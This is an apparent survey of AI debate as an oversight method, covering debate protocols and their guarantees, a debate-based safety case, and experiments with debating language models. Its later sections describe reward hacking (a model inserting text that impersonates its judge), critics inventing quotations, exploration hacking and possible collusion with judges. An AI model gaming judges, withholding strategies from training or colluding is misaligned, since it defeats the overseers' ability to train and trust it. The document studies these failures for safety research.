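In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano (2020) tested debate with human debaters and judges and found that this problem arises in practice. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal flaw that neither side could locate. Both debaters know the conclusion is false, but the honest one can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.

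Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a 2,048-bit number that is the product of two large primes. A fast test shows that it has factors, but nobody knows what they are. Suppose Alice claims that it has none. The smaller factor must be below 2^1024, so she splits the numbers up to that point in half and claims that neither half contains a factor. Bob knows that one of these claims is false but not which one. If he guesses, and Alice keeps halving the range he picks, he has to guess right 1,024 times in a row to expose her.

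A judge might see through this argument, because Bob could explain that factors are hard to find even when they exist. But Barnes and Christiano could build less obvious versions for all the physics questions they studied, such as one about a ball on a string. Their method starts with a subclaim that is probably true if the debater's answer is right and has about a 50% chance of being true if the answer is wrong. The debater argues that the subclaim is true and supports the answer, then repeats the process. If the answer is wrong and the subclaims are independent, the chance that ten of them are all true is about one in a thousand. The debater can therefore be almost sure that the argument rests on a false premise without knowing which one it is.

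Judges can't reject an argument just for being long, because honest arguments can be as long as dishonest ones. One honest physics argument had about 30 steps when it was less than half complete, and the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a step to favour the honest side. A dishonest debater can also claim that a sound argument must contain an error somewhere. Random checks don't help much, because if an argument has 1,000 steps and one flaw, checking 100 of them misses the flaw 90% of the time.

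Barnes and Christiano conclude that if the debaters' computation is limited, we can trust only answers that the debaters have the resources to verify. In complexity theory, this reduces the problems debate can solve from PSPACE to MA, the class of problems whose solutions a fast randomised algorithm can check. Barnes and Christiano consider this a serious restriction. An expert can be justifiably confident in an answer because of long experience, yet be unable to write out an argument that a layperson could check step by step.

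### Doubly-efficient debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, avoid the problem by making Alice write out her whole argument. They treat the question as a computation with T steps, some of which call for a human judgement. In its simplest form, the debate works as follows:

1. Alice writes down the result of every step, ending with her answer.
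2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong, or accepts the answer.
3. The judge checks only the step Bob named, asking for a human judgement if the step needs one.

If Alice's answer is wrong, at least one step doesn't follow from the steps before it. Bob can find it by going through the transcript, which takes about as much work as doing the computation once. If her answer is right and she has made no mistakes, no step fails the check. With a million steps, Bob needs only 20 bits to name one. The protocol is "doubly efficient" because the honest debaters need time roughly proportional to T, and the judge needs far less.

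This version uses cross-examination, which lets debaters question independent copies of each other and lets the judge read selected parts of the transcript. Without it, Alice states what the computer's memory would contain halfway through, and Bob chooses which half of the computation to dispute. This resembles the prime-counting game, except that Bob can rerun the computation to find the faulty half, because T grows only polynomially with the size of the question. In this game, the judge's work grows with the amount of memory.

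The formal guarantee has two parts, with numbers c > 1/2 > s:

- **Completeness:** if Alice's claim is true, her honest strategy persuades the judge with probability at least c, whatever Bob does.
- **Soundness:** if her claim is false, Bob's honest strategy keeps that probability to at most s, whatever Alice does.

Both hold even if the dishonest side has unlimited computing power. In the simple protocol, c is 1 and s is 0, so the honest side always wins.

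We can turn these guarantees into a zero-sum game by giving Alice a score of 1 if she persuades the judge and −1 if she doesn't, with Bob receiving the opposite. A true claim is then worth at least 2c − 1 to her, which is positive, and a false one at most 2s − 1, which is negative. So if Alice can choose which answer to defend, she chooses the right one in every equilibrium.

### When people disagree about a step

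Human judgements vary, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also give a protocol in which each judgement has a probability. Their example is a review of research on whether caffeine helps college students learn. Alice excludes a study and estimates that three quarters of people would say it has a clear methodological flaw. If Bob disputes this estimate, the judge polls human raters, and Alice wins if the result is close enough to three quarters.

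The protocol also prevents Alice from choosing random outcomes to suit herself, the problem described in the last section. At each step, both debaters supply a random number between 0 and 1, and the fractional part of the sum determines the outcome. Each number comes from a copy of the debater that can't see the other number, so neither debater can steer the result as long as the other's number is random.

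Small errors in the probabilities could still add up over many steps. The theorem therefore assumes that changing every judgement's probability by at most δ changes the probability of the final answer by less than Kδ, for some number K. The honest side then wins at least 60% of the time, and the number of human judgements grows with K² but not with T. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would raise a 60% chance of winning to about 98%.

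The number of judgements can be large even though it doesn't grow with T. With K = 1, the protocol's constants give about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. A tighter analysis could probably reduce this.

A bigger limitation is that a human must be able, in principle, to check the whole written argument. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an AI may reach an answer by a short computation whose human-checkable version is too long to write. For example, if a computation of n steps needed an argument of n³ steps, a computation of 10,000 steps would need an argument of a trillion steps. Debaters could then explore only part of the argument, as in the 2018 game, and obfuscation would again be possible.

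### Prover-estimator debate

The protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) again explores one branch of the argument, but Bob no longer has to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, splits claims into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, only assigns probabilities to them, and Alice has to show where his probabilities are wrong.

1. Alice answers yes or no, and Bob states the probability that the answer is yes.
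2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, about right or too high, and splits the claim into q subclaims.
3. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities decides which subclaims count as true, and an agreed rule turns them into a verdict of 1 or 0 on the claim. If Alice said "too low", she earns the verdict minus Bob's earlier probability. If she said "too high", she earns the reverse, and if she said "about right", she earns nothing.
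5. Alice picks a subclaim, and the process repeats from step 2 with Bob's probability for it. In the last round, a human judgement takes the place of the draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum. The payoffs increase by a fixed factor each round. Alice also starts with a small reward proportional to the probability Bob assigned to her answer.

Suppose Alice supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither debater knows which. In the old game, Bob would have to pick one to challenge and would pick the false one 10% of the time. Here he can say that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This makes the overall claim certainly false, which matches his initial estimate, so Alice gains nothing from step 4. Each subclaim has a 90% chance of being true. If Alice picks one and says that 90% is too low,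 she gains 0.1 when it is true and loses 0.9 when it is false, for an average of 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0. Saying "too high" also averages zero, because she doesn't know which subclaim is false.

If all ten subclaims are true and Bob gives the same probabilities, Alice can pick any of them, say "too low" and gain 0.1 for certain. Bob does better to admit that she is right, because she then keeps only the starting reward, 1/100 in this example. An honest Alice therefore earns 1/100 and a dishonest one earns nothing, a small difference because one false subclaim is enough to overturn the answer.

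### Stability and the Stackelberg guarantee

The protocol needs arguments that don't depend too much on any one subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a step ρ-stable if, for every ε, changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. A claim that needs all ten of its subclaims has ρ = 10. If a claim instead depends on whether most published studies support it, and two thirds do, overturning it would mean discrediting a quarter of the supporting studies, so ρ = 4.

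If the argument has d levels of subclaims, an honest Alice can earn at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average against any Bob, provided that every step is ρ-stable and she knows the answer to every subclaim. If she is dishonest, Bob can limit her average payoff over all questions to about 1/ρ^(d+1) times the fraction she answers correctly, whether or not the steps are stable. When the only available arguments are unstable, the protocol rejects some true claims but doesn't reward false ones. Mathematical proofs can be unstable because one wrong step can invalidate the whole proof, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking such proofs by machine instead.

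The proof must show that Bob needs only moderately more computation than Alice. It starts with uniform probabilities. If a test available to Alice can distinguish them from the truth, the proof adjusts them to defeat that test, and it repeats this step until no such test remains. Nobody could carry out this procedure, because it uses the true answers. It shows only that a suitable Bob of limited size exists, and training would have to find him by other means. The bound on his size also contains a factor of 2^(3q) for q subclaims, which is about a billion when q is 10, so q has to be small.

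Bob's strategy depends on Alice's, so the guarantee is stated for a Stackelberg equilibrium with Alice as the leader. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that Alice answers correctly with probability above 1 − 5ε in every approximate equilibrium of this kind.

The approximation has to be very close. No deviation may gain as much as ε/ρ^(d+1), and each assumption about the argument may fail on at most that fraction of questions. With ε = 0.01 and ρ = 4, the limit is 1 in 25,600 for three levels of subclaims (d = 3) and about 1 in 420 million for ten (d = 10).

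The theorem's history is also a reason for caution. The first preprint, from 2025, defined stability in a way that caused an error in its main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found the error and corrected it in the 2026 version.

### The instance-optimal protocol

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) presents a simpler protocol than prover-estimator debate for the same kind of problem. Alice states a definite answer to each subclaim. Bob then either shows that her argument is too sensitive to errors, in which case she loses at once, or picks a subclaim at random for the next round. After d rounds, a human checks the remaining subclaim.

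For example, Alice might claim that 66 of 99 published papers support a conclusion. If most of the papers don't support it, she must be wrong about at least 17 of the 66. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a roughly 26% chance of choosing a false subclaim. If Alice instead claims that 50 of the 99 support it, a single error could change the majority, so Bob can object that the argument is too sensitive.

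For other rules for combining subclaims, Bob uses a linear program to give each subclaim a weight. The program minimizes the sum of the weights while ensuring that any set of errors that would overturn the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. This minimum sum is called the fractional block sensitivity, and it equals the stability number ρ. In the example, each of the 66 papers gets a weight of 1/17, for a sum of about 3.9.

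Bob picks each subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is wrong, her false subclaims have a total weight of at least 1, so he picks one of them with probability at least 1/ρ. The same reasoning applies at every level, so a single debate with d levels catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this is 1 in 64, and about 293 debates are enough to catch her with 99% probability. Checking the whole argument would take 99³ (nearly a million) human judgements.

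Li and colleagues describe honesty as a dominant strategy for both debaters. This is strictly true for Alice, who wins every debate, whatever Bob does, if she knows a suitable argument for the right answer. The claim holds only approximately for Bob, because choosing at random will almost certainly catch a wrong answer after enough debates, which leaves him little to gain from another strategy. But in a single debate, he would do better to pick the false subclaim if he knew which one it was.

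This is stronger than the Stackelberg guarantee in two ways. First, Bob can use one fixed method against every Alice, so neither debater has to keep adapting to the other during training. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Second, this guarantee holds for each question. Prover-estimator debate ensures only that Alice doesn't gain from wrong answers on average, so she could still gain from them on some questions.

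The protocol is "instance-optimal" because no other could do much better on the same argument. Li and colleagues prove that a checker who is right with probability at least 1 − ε must consult human judgement at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d times. For 90% reliability with ρ = 4 and three levels (d = 3), that is at least 52 times, including Bob's predictions of what people would say. They treat human judgement as a black box that anyone can query but nobody can look inside.

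The guarantee still rests on several assumptions:

- Everyone must agree on how the subclaims determine the claim, and people must be able to check that a split is valid.
- Alice must be able to answer every subclaim and find an argument with low sensitivity at each step.
- Human judgements at the end must be correct.

The last assumption matters because the protocol relies on catching rare failures. If the judge wrongly rejects 1% of true subclaims, an honest Alice will lose at least one of 293 debates about 95% of the time. A developer could compare Alice's loss rate with the judge's expected error rate. But with ten levels, the guaranteed chance of catching a lie falls to about one in a million per debate, far below 1%.

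Low sensitivity isn't enough if the argument has too many levels. In the RSA example, each step has only two subclaims and a ρ of 2, but there are 1,024 levels, so random choices would almost never reach the factor. Splitting the range into more parts at each step would reduce the number of levels but raise ρ. The protocol limits obfuscation by accepting only arguments for which random checks are likely enough to work. This is close to Barnes and Christiano's conclusion that an argument must be small or robust to be trustworthy.

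### How much the judge has to read

*Debate is efficient with your time* studies how many bits of the question and the debate a judge must read to reach the right verdict. It represents a computation as a circuit of gates, each of which combines two bits into one. Alice writes down the output of every gate, and Bob names one that is wrong. The judge reads that gate's number, its output and its two inputs. For a circuit with s gates, the judge reads log₂ s + 3 bits, or 23 bits for a million gates.

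The same method can check the judge's own reasoning. If the judge would normally run a long calculation on the transcript, Alice writes out that calculation too, and Bob names a faulty step. The paper uses this to prove that any question a polynomial-time judge can settle by debate can also be settled by a debate in which the judge reads only O(log n) bits, where n is the length of the question.

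This is nearly the best possible. Each bit the judge reads has two possible values, so it can lead to at most two choices of which bit to read next. Across all possible outcomes, a judge who reads at most ℓ bits can therefore look at fewer than 2^ℓ different positions. If the answer depends on all n bits of the question, the judge must read more than log₂ n bits. Letting the judge choose at random saves at most about three bits.

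For a million-bit question, the paper gives a minimum of around 20 bits, however complex the problem is. The constant factor can make the true number larger. If the judge's own calculation needs n³ gates, the method takes about 63 bits.

A human judge might also need much more context than these bits to understand a disputed step. The result also doesn't solve obfuscation, since Bob still has to find the faulty gate. The paper leaves open whether reading so few bits can suffice when the debaters' computation is limited.

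### Comparing the protocols

The table gives the resources required, up to constant factors. T is the length of the written argument, q is the number of subclaims per step, and d is the number of levels.

| Protocol | Debaters' cost | Judge's cost | Guarantee | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original debate (2018) | Unlimited | Polynomial time | Honest side beats any opponent | Optimal debaters, reliable judge |
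| Doubly-efficient, fixed judgements | T log T | One disputed step | Honest side beats any opponent | Alice can write the full argument |
| Doubly-efficient, varying judgements | K²T log T | K² judgements | Honest side wins at least 60% against any opponent | Full argument, small K |
| Prover-estimator | Bob needs more than Alice, by a factor that includes 2^(3q) | One judgement per debate, about ρ^d debates for a useful signal | Stackelberg equilibrium, average over questions | Stable argument, subclaims Alice can answer |
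| Instance-optimal | Alice answers dq subclaims, Bob solves d linear programs | One judgement per debate, about ρ^d debates | Dominant strategies, every question | Same, plus correct judgements and an agreed way to combine subclaims |
| Minimal reading | Unlimited | About log n bits | Honest side beats any opponent | Optimal debaters |

### From an equilibrium to an honest model

All these theorems describe what optimal debaters do. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what else a developer would have to show. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In theirs, an AI company uses a slightly superhuman agent for its own AI research and wants to rule out sabotage, such as false results. They define honesty as giving correct answers and plan to train the agent by prover-estimator debate.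 Their case makes four claims:

1. Training has come close to a global equilibrium of the debate game.
2. At such an equilibrium, the agent makes few mistakes.
3. The error rate stays low after deployment.
4. The remaining mistakes can't cause unacceptable harm.

An equilibrium theorem supports only part of the second claim. The first claim is hard to establish because training can get stuck at a local equilibrium, where small changes to either debater don't help but a very different strategy would. Algorithms can find Stackelberg equilibria efficiently in games small enough to write out as a table, but Buhl and colleagues say this is weak evidence about neural networks. Honest arguments could also take too long to learn if the model has to turn knowledge gained from experience into long chains of reasoning.

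Buhl and colleagues are most concerned about exploration hacking, in which a model deliberately avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For example, a debater might never use a good counterargument, to keep people from learning about it. A theorem about equilibrium doesn't prevent this, even if honesty is a dominant strategy, because reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries.

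One test they propose is to freeze Alice and keep training Bob against her. If her reward hardly falls, this is evidence against exploration hacking. Like estimating the duality gap by training a new opponent, this test can fail if the new training also misses the best reply. They know of no robust way to guarantee enough exploration and call this a major gap.

The second claim also depends on the human judges. Their random errors should average out over training, but the model would learn to exploit systematic ones. Developers could check judges' verdicts against known answers in mathematics, though the results might not carry over to questions without known answers. If another model imitates human judges to save time, it could misrepresent their views, perhaps in collusion with the debaters. Alice could also use a word in different senses in different subclaims, so that each subclaim looks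 true but the argument fails. Cross-examination can expose this, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it.

For the third claim, Buhl and colleagues would continue debate training during deployment, so that the agent faces the same incentives as before. For the fourth, they would run the agent in an offline data centre for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and then reset it. The company would use the resulting research paper only if it passed several further debates. This setup limits the harm from occasional errors but wouldn't be enough where a single wrong action could be catastrophic. Buhl and colleagues don't think anyone could yet make a strong case for safety this way.

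## What experiments with debating models have found

The theorems about debate assume reliable judges and optimal debaters, but experiments have neither. If Irving and colleagues are right that lying is harder than refuting a lie, debaters who defend the truth should win more often, and their advantage should grow as debaters become more persuasive. Judges should also decide more accurately after a debate than with one adviser or no help, and training on the game should give a better reward signal. Researchers have tested these predictions on questions whose answers they know, so they can check the judge's verdicts.

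### How often the honest side wins

Most early experiments assign the right answer to one debater and a wrong answer to the other. The judge has to pick one of the two, so the honest side's win rate equals the judge's accuracy. In the 2018 experiment with handwritten digits, the honest side won 88.9% of debates, while a judge who saw six random pixels and no debate was right 59.4% of the time.

Later experiments mostly use QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long stories. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk about this work, describes a setup in which the debaters read a story of 5,000 to 8,000 words and the judge sees only their arguments and verified quotations from it. The debaters' access to the story stands in for expertise. The judge chooses between two answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

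The first experiments, by Parrish and others in 2022, found that debates of one or two turns between people didn't significantly help human judges. In 2023, Julian Michael and others used stronger human debaters and longer debates, and the judges were right 84% of the time. GPT-4 also debated in that trial but was not yet effective.

Akbir Khan and others had more success with language models in 2024. After reading debates, a weaker model was right 76% of the time, compared with 48% when it saw neither the story nor a debate. People were right 88% of the time, compared with 60%. Judges also became more accurate when Khan and others made the debaters more persuasive by generating several arguments and keeping the ones most likely to convince a judge. Another 2024 study, led by Zachary Kenton at Google DeepMind, also found that stronger debaters made judges more accurate, but the effect was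 smaller.

The trend may not continue as the skill gap between debaters and judge widens. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) cites a 2025 comparison of four oversight games by Engels and others. Debate had the highest success rate at a fixed skill gap, but success rates in all four games fell as the overseen system became stronger.

A high average accuracy also doesn't show that debaters would tell the truth if they could choose their own answers. Suppose the debater arguing for the correct answer wins every debate on 80% of questions and loses every debate on the other 20%. The judge's accuracy is 80%, but optimal debaters would lie on that 20%. If the debater arguing for the correct answer instead won 80% of the debates on each question, the judge's accuracy would still be 80%, but optimal debaters would never lie.

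### Debate compared with a single adviser

Experiments usually compare debate with consultancy, in which one model argues for an assigned answer that is wrong half the time. Consultancy stands in for RLHF, where a person judges a model's answer without hearing an opponent. In the 2023 trial with human debaters, judges were right 84% of the time with a debate and 74% with a consultant.

Some of debate's advantage comes from the judge hearing both sides. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, tested double consultancy, where the judge reads arguments for both answers but neither model sees the other's argument. This closed most of the gap between single consultancy and debate, so less of the gap can be due to refutation.

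Debate's advantage also shrinks when the judge can read the story, which suggests that debaters help partly by finding the relevant passages. The 2024 DeepMind study tested debate on mathematics, coding, logic and image questions, as well as on questions about texts hidden from the judge. Debate beat consultancy on every type of task when the consultant was assigned an answer. It also beat having the judge answer directly on the hidden texts, but results on the other tasks were mixed.

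Consultancy may be an unfairly weak baseline if the consultant has to defend an answer it considers wrong. Elasky and colleagues avoid this by letting a proposer write its own solution and argue for it. In the debate version, a critic decides whether to agree, and the judge then says whether the solution is correct. The judge can see the whole problem.

They measure the judge's performance by macro-F1, which averages its F1 scores on correct and incorrect solutions. The F1 score on incorrect solutions, for example, combines the share of incorrect solutions that the judge identifies with the share of its "incorrect" verdicts that are right. If 70% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts every solution has an accuracy of 70% but a macro-F1 of 0.41. The table gives the change in macro-F1 (in hundredths) from consultancy to debate, and the share of problems that each model solves alone.

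| Task | Debater | Judge | Debater alone | Judge alone | Change in macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 |
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 |

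Neither of the two small changes is statistically significant. A stronger debater is not enough, because the first and third pairs have almost the same gap in solving ability but very different results. Prompting also matters, since the first pair gained only 7.3 with a simpler prompt.

Elasky and colleagues find that debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections instead of just summarising them. Both conditions were present in the three pairs where debate helped and both were absent in the other two, so the experiment can't show whether either would be enough alone. They present this as a hypothesis because they tested only five pairs.

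Where debate helped, it mostly helped judges reject wrong solutions. The share of wrong solutions they accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right solutions they rejected stayed roughly the same. This is useful for training, because accepting a wrong solution rewards the mistake. Further rounds of rebuttal had no measurable benefit beyond that of the critic's first objection.

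### Human judges and model judges

Debate may help human judges in cases where it doesn't help model judges. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) tested debate on claims about ten little-known scientific and technological developments, such as mirror life. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued for opposite claims in three turns each, of at most 100 words. The researchers chose judges so that about half started with a mistaken belief about the general topic.

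Human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. But the debate group started lower, so it had more room to improve. The reported percentages are consistent with groups of 92 and 80 judges. At those sizes, the 9-point difference in final accuracy has a standard error of about 8 points, so it isn't strong evidence that debate beats consultancy.

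Accuracy on a related claim that the debate hadn't covered rose from 50.6% to 58.4%, but this change was not statistically significant. Weighted voting among several people gave the highest accuracy, 65.3%, up from 45.8% before the debate.

Model judges had mixed results. When not told to hold a particular belief, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4% accuracy, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance. No method of combining several models' verdicts significantly raised accuracy. When similar models discussed a verdict, those in the minority gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, whereas in a diverse panel they gave up wrong answers more often.

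### Training debaters by self-play

In 2023, researchers at Anthropic trained models to debate but found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy. Arnesen and colleagues reported the first such improvement in 2024. They trained Llama 3 8B in two stages to debate questions about stories from the QuALITY dataset, and hid the stories from the judge.

First, the model learned to imitate transcripts of debates by people and GPT-4. Then it debated a copy of itself and was trained on pairs of speeches for the same side, using a modified version of DPO. The reward for a speech was the judge's expected confidence in that side at the end of the debate. Ordinary DPO uses only which speech did better, but this version also uses the size of the difference in reward.

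The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on human verdicts. The fine-tuning was necessary partly because the original model agreed with consultants 72% of the time, although they were right only half the time.

Arnesen and colleagues found that debate training raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points without using any correct answers, so the honest side gained more from training than the dishonest side. When they trained consultants to persuade the same judge, accuracy showed no upward trend, even with double consultancy. This supports the prediction that greater persuasiveness helps judges find the truth in debate but not necessarily in consultancy.

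But the researchers assigned every answer, so the model had no chance to learn which answer to give. It spent half of its practice defending wrong ones. The experiment shows that debate training can improve a judge's verdicts, but not that it makes a model's own answers more truthful.

### Debate training against reward hacking

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) let the model choose its own answers. In RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback), a language model replaces human judges. Reward hacking means earning more reward by exploiting the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task better.

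Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics problems. The judge was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept fixed during training. The judge could solve about 67% of the validation problems itself. The model in training started slightly below this level but soon passed it.

They compared three methods:

- **Single-player training:** Alice writes a solution, and the judge decides whether her final answer is right.
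- **Debate:** Bob sees Alice's solution and criticises it before the judge decides. The judge votes eight times. If a share r of the votes goes to Alice, she earns r and Bob earns 1 − r, so the game is constant-sum apart from penalties for length and format.
- **Training on correct answers:** A program compares Alice's final answer with the known answer. This is a reference point for what perfect verdicts could achieve.

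Alice and Bob were the same model with different prompts. Both could reason privately, but Bob's visible criticism was limited to 50, 100 or 150 words. The first two methods used the correct answers only to measure results, not for training.

With single-player training, reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. Alice learned to insert text impersonating the judge, which appeared in about 90% of solutions by 30% of the way through training. The judge's own explanations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

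Debate largely prevented this decline. The correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth stayed stable for much longer, and Alice's accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This is useful because on tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

Debate raised peak accuracy only slightly. It reached 74.7% on validation problems, compared with 72.6% for single-player training and 77.3% for training on correct answers. Debate thus closed about 45% of the gap between the other two methods, but that figure depends on a single run of training on correct answers. Kenton and colleagues give a 99.87% probability that debate's peak was higher than that of single-player training. They acknowledge that this is overconfident, because it treats several attempts at the same problem as independent.

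They also pooled three single-player runs with different random seeds and four debate runs with different word limits or prompts. Debate used a quarter of the single-player learning rate and spent only half of each batch on Alice's solutions. Slower training could explain some of the delay in reward hacking, but would not by itself explain the higher peak.

### How the result depends on the judge and the prompts

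Kenton and colleagues weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. In single-player training, the model then learned to exploit the judge faster. Debate slowed the decline in accuracy, and letting Alice reply to Bob slowed it further. With this reply, accuracy under the weakened judge was almost the same as under the normal judge with a single criticism. The reply gave no advantage with the normal judge.

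Verdicts improved even though both debaters had learned to argue badly. In front of the weakened judge, Bob often invented quotations or falsely claimed that Alice had misread the problem, and Alice used capital letters and accusations in her replies.

In another test, a prompt told Alice to give wrong answers. Debate training overcame the instruction, and accuracy eventually peaked at about the same level as without it. Single-player training also overcame it, so the reward alone seems to have been enough to change this behaviour. Debate again reached a higher peak and produced a more reliable judge. Overriding an instruction is much easier than correcting behaviour that a model has learned.

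### Criticism and the preference game

One preliminary experiment by Kenton and colleagues comes close to comparing debate with the preference game. They ran the preference game in self-play, showing the judge two solutions from the same model and giving the preferred one a reward of 1 and the other 0.

The model exploited the judge faster than when the judge saw one solution at a time. Kenton and colleagues explain that the judge's preferences depended on things other than correctness. An opponent and a constant-sum payoff were therefore not enough to prevent reward hacking, though a critic helped. The experiment was preliminary and had no separate validation problems.

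### When the critic exploits the judge

Debate worked only with a limit on Bob's criticism. Without that limit, his responses grew much longer and he won on almost every problem by exploiting the judge's preference for long text. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that accuracy then collapsed.

Bob has an advantage because he sees Alice's solution before he speaks, while Alice has to prepare for every possible objection. This doesn't matter if he uses it to find real errors. But if he can make the judge reject any solution, Alice gets almost no reward whether her answer is right or wrong, so she no longer learns mathematics from it.

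Brown-Cohen and Kenton don't require Bob to be honest, because only Alice's first answer would be deployed. They compare Bob to a defence lawyer, who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. During training, Bob learned to attack correct solutions even when prompted to confirm them. Bob sometimes found skipped steps, but also quibbled about ambiguous wording in the problems.

Some errors can't be explained within the 150-word limit. Kenton and colleagues think that, unless developers restrict the players, debate training will probably lead them to exploit the judge. The researchers don't yet have a way to restrict Bob's tricks without also restricting his useful criticism.

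Another 2026 experiment, which Kenton and colleagues describe as concurrent work, had the same problem. Researchers trained a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters to debate mathematics problems before a weaker judge. The model could already solve most of the problems, so they limited its reasoning to 768 tokens to leave room for improvement. Solutions became more accurate, but the critic learned to exploit the judge with spurious objections. Accuracy improved in both experiments, but they differed in how reliable the judge's verdicts were.

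### Whether the critic has to learn

A fixed critic would take less compute than a trained one and be less likely to exploit the judge. Arcadia Alignment, a research group, tested this in 2026 by selecting among sampled responses instead of training a model. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions and 50 criticisms of each solution. After reading each criticism, Qwen3.6-35B estimated the chance that the solution was right.

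This gives a small game that a computer can analyse directly:

1. For each solution, select the criticisms that most lower the judge's estimate.
2. Score the solution by the judge's estimate after those criticisms.
3. Select the solutions with the highest scores.

For example, suppose the judge rates a wrong solution at 80% and a right one at 60%, but the strongest criticisms lower these ratings to 30% and 50%. Selection then picks the right solution only with the critic.

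The researchers can vary how hard each player optimises. If we rank N responses from worst to best, choosing the best of n random draws with replacement selects the response with rank k with probability

(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n.

With 50 responses and ten draws, the best response has an 18% chance of being selected. Giving one player more draws makes it stronger without changing the other player.

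The tests covered 28 problems in programming, visual puzzles and formal mathematics. On the programming problems, selecting solutions directly by the judge's estimate lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reduced or removed this drop. Letting the solver reply improved accuracy further on programming and puzzles, but lowered it on formal mathematics.

Choosing stronger criticisms gave no detectable benefit over choosing them at random. In preliminary experiments by Kenton and colleagues, training against a frozen critic did no better than single-player training, though one would be enough if the first result carried over to training. They conclude that Bob, the critic, has to learn alongside Alice.

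Both results could be right, because best-of-ten selection may be too weak to find solutions that fool a fixed critic, while a long training run could learn tricks that work on many problems. Arcadia Alignment suggests a similar explanation and doesn't rule out a small benefit from a stronger critic. Its debaters also couldn't reason privately, so they often raised several false objections before finding a real one, which could make the judge distrust them.

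### Null results for competitive training

*Does the Competitive Component of Adversarial Self-Play Improve Legal Reasoning?* (Kim, 2026) tested whether an opponent improves training when everything else stays the same. A student model drafted legal arguments, and an adversary attacked them. The student earned an extra reward if its argument survived. A control model had comparable training without the adversary or the extra reward.

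An independent judge then compared the two models' arguments without knowing which model had written them. The model trained with an adversary won 28 comparisons, lost 29 and tied 9. In another pilot with a stronger adversary, each side won 32 comparisons and 2 were ties.

These samples are small. In the first comparison, 28 wins out of 57, excluding ties, are compatible with a true win rate from about 36% to 62%, so the comparison could have missed a moderate benefit. Kim calls the study underpowered. An earlier test with 18 cases seemed to show a 29% advantage for competitive training, but the advantage disappeared when Kim increased the number of cases to 29.

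The extra reward also failed to work as intended. It relied on overlap between the legal authorities the two sides cited and those in a reference answer. A good adversary cites law that supports the other side, so its citations rarely overlapped with the reference. Its reply therefore had almost no effect on the student's reward, and the competitive model trained on nearly the same signal as the control.

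We can infer little from this result about debate before a judge, because in Kim's training a program checked the citations and no judge's verdict decided who won. But in the DeepMind experiment, debate's main benefit was protecting a judge from exploitation. Kim's study still shows that adding an adversary doesn't guarantee better reasoning, and that researchers need to check whether the adversary changes the reward at all.

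In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report another failure, with prover-estimator debate. They trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on QuALITY questions. The estimator's accuracy stayed around 60%, and the prover's average reward stayed near or below zero. They conclude that the theory's incentives don't lead to equilibria that models can learn.

Guan and Hou's experiment shows only that this training didn't work, not that it led to a bad equilibrium, because the prover hardly moved away from its starting policy. In a transcript from the 3-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims had little to do with the original claim. Guan and Hou also trained the estimator to predict whether subclaims were correct instead of to minimise the prover's payoff, so the two players weren't playing the zero-sum game in the theorem.

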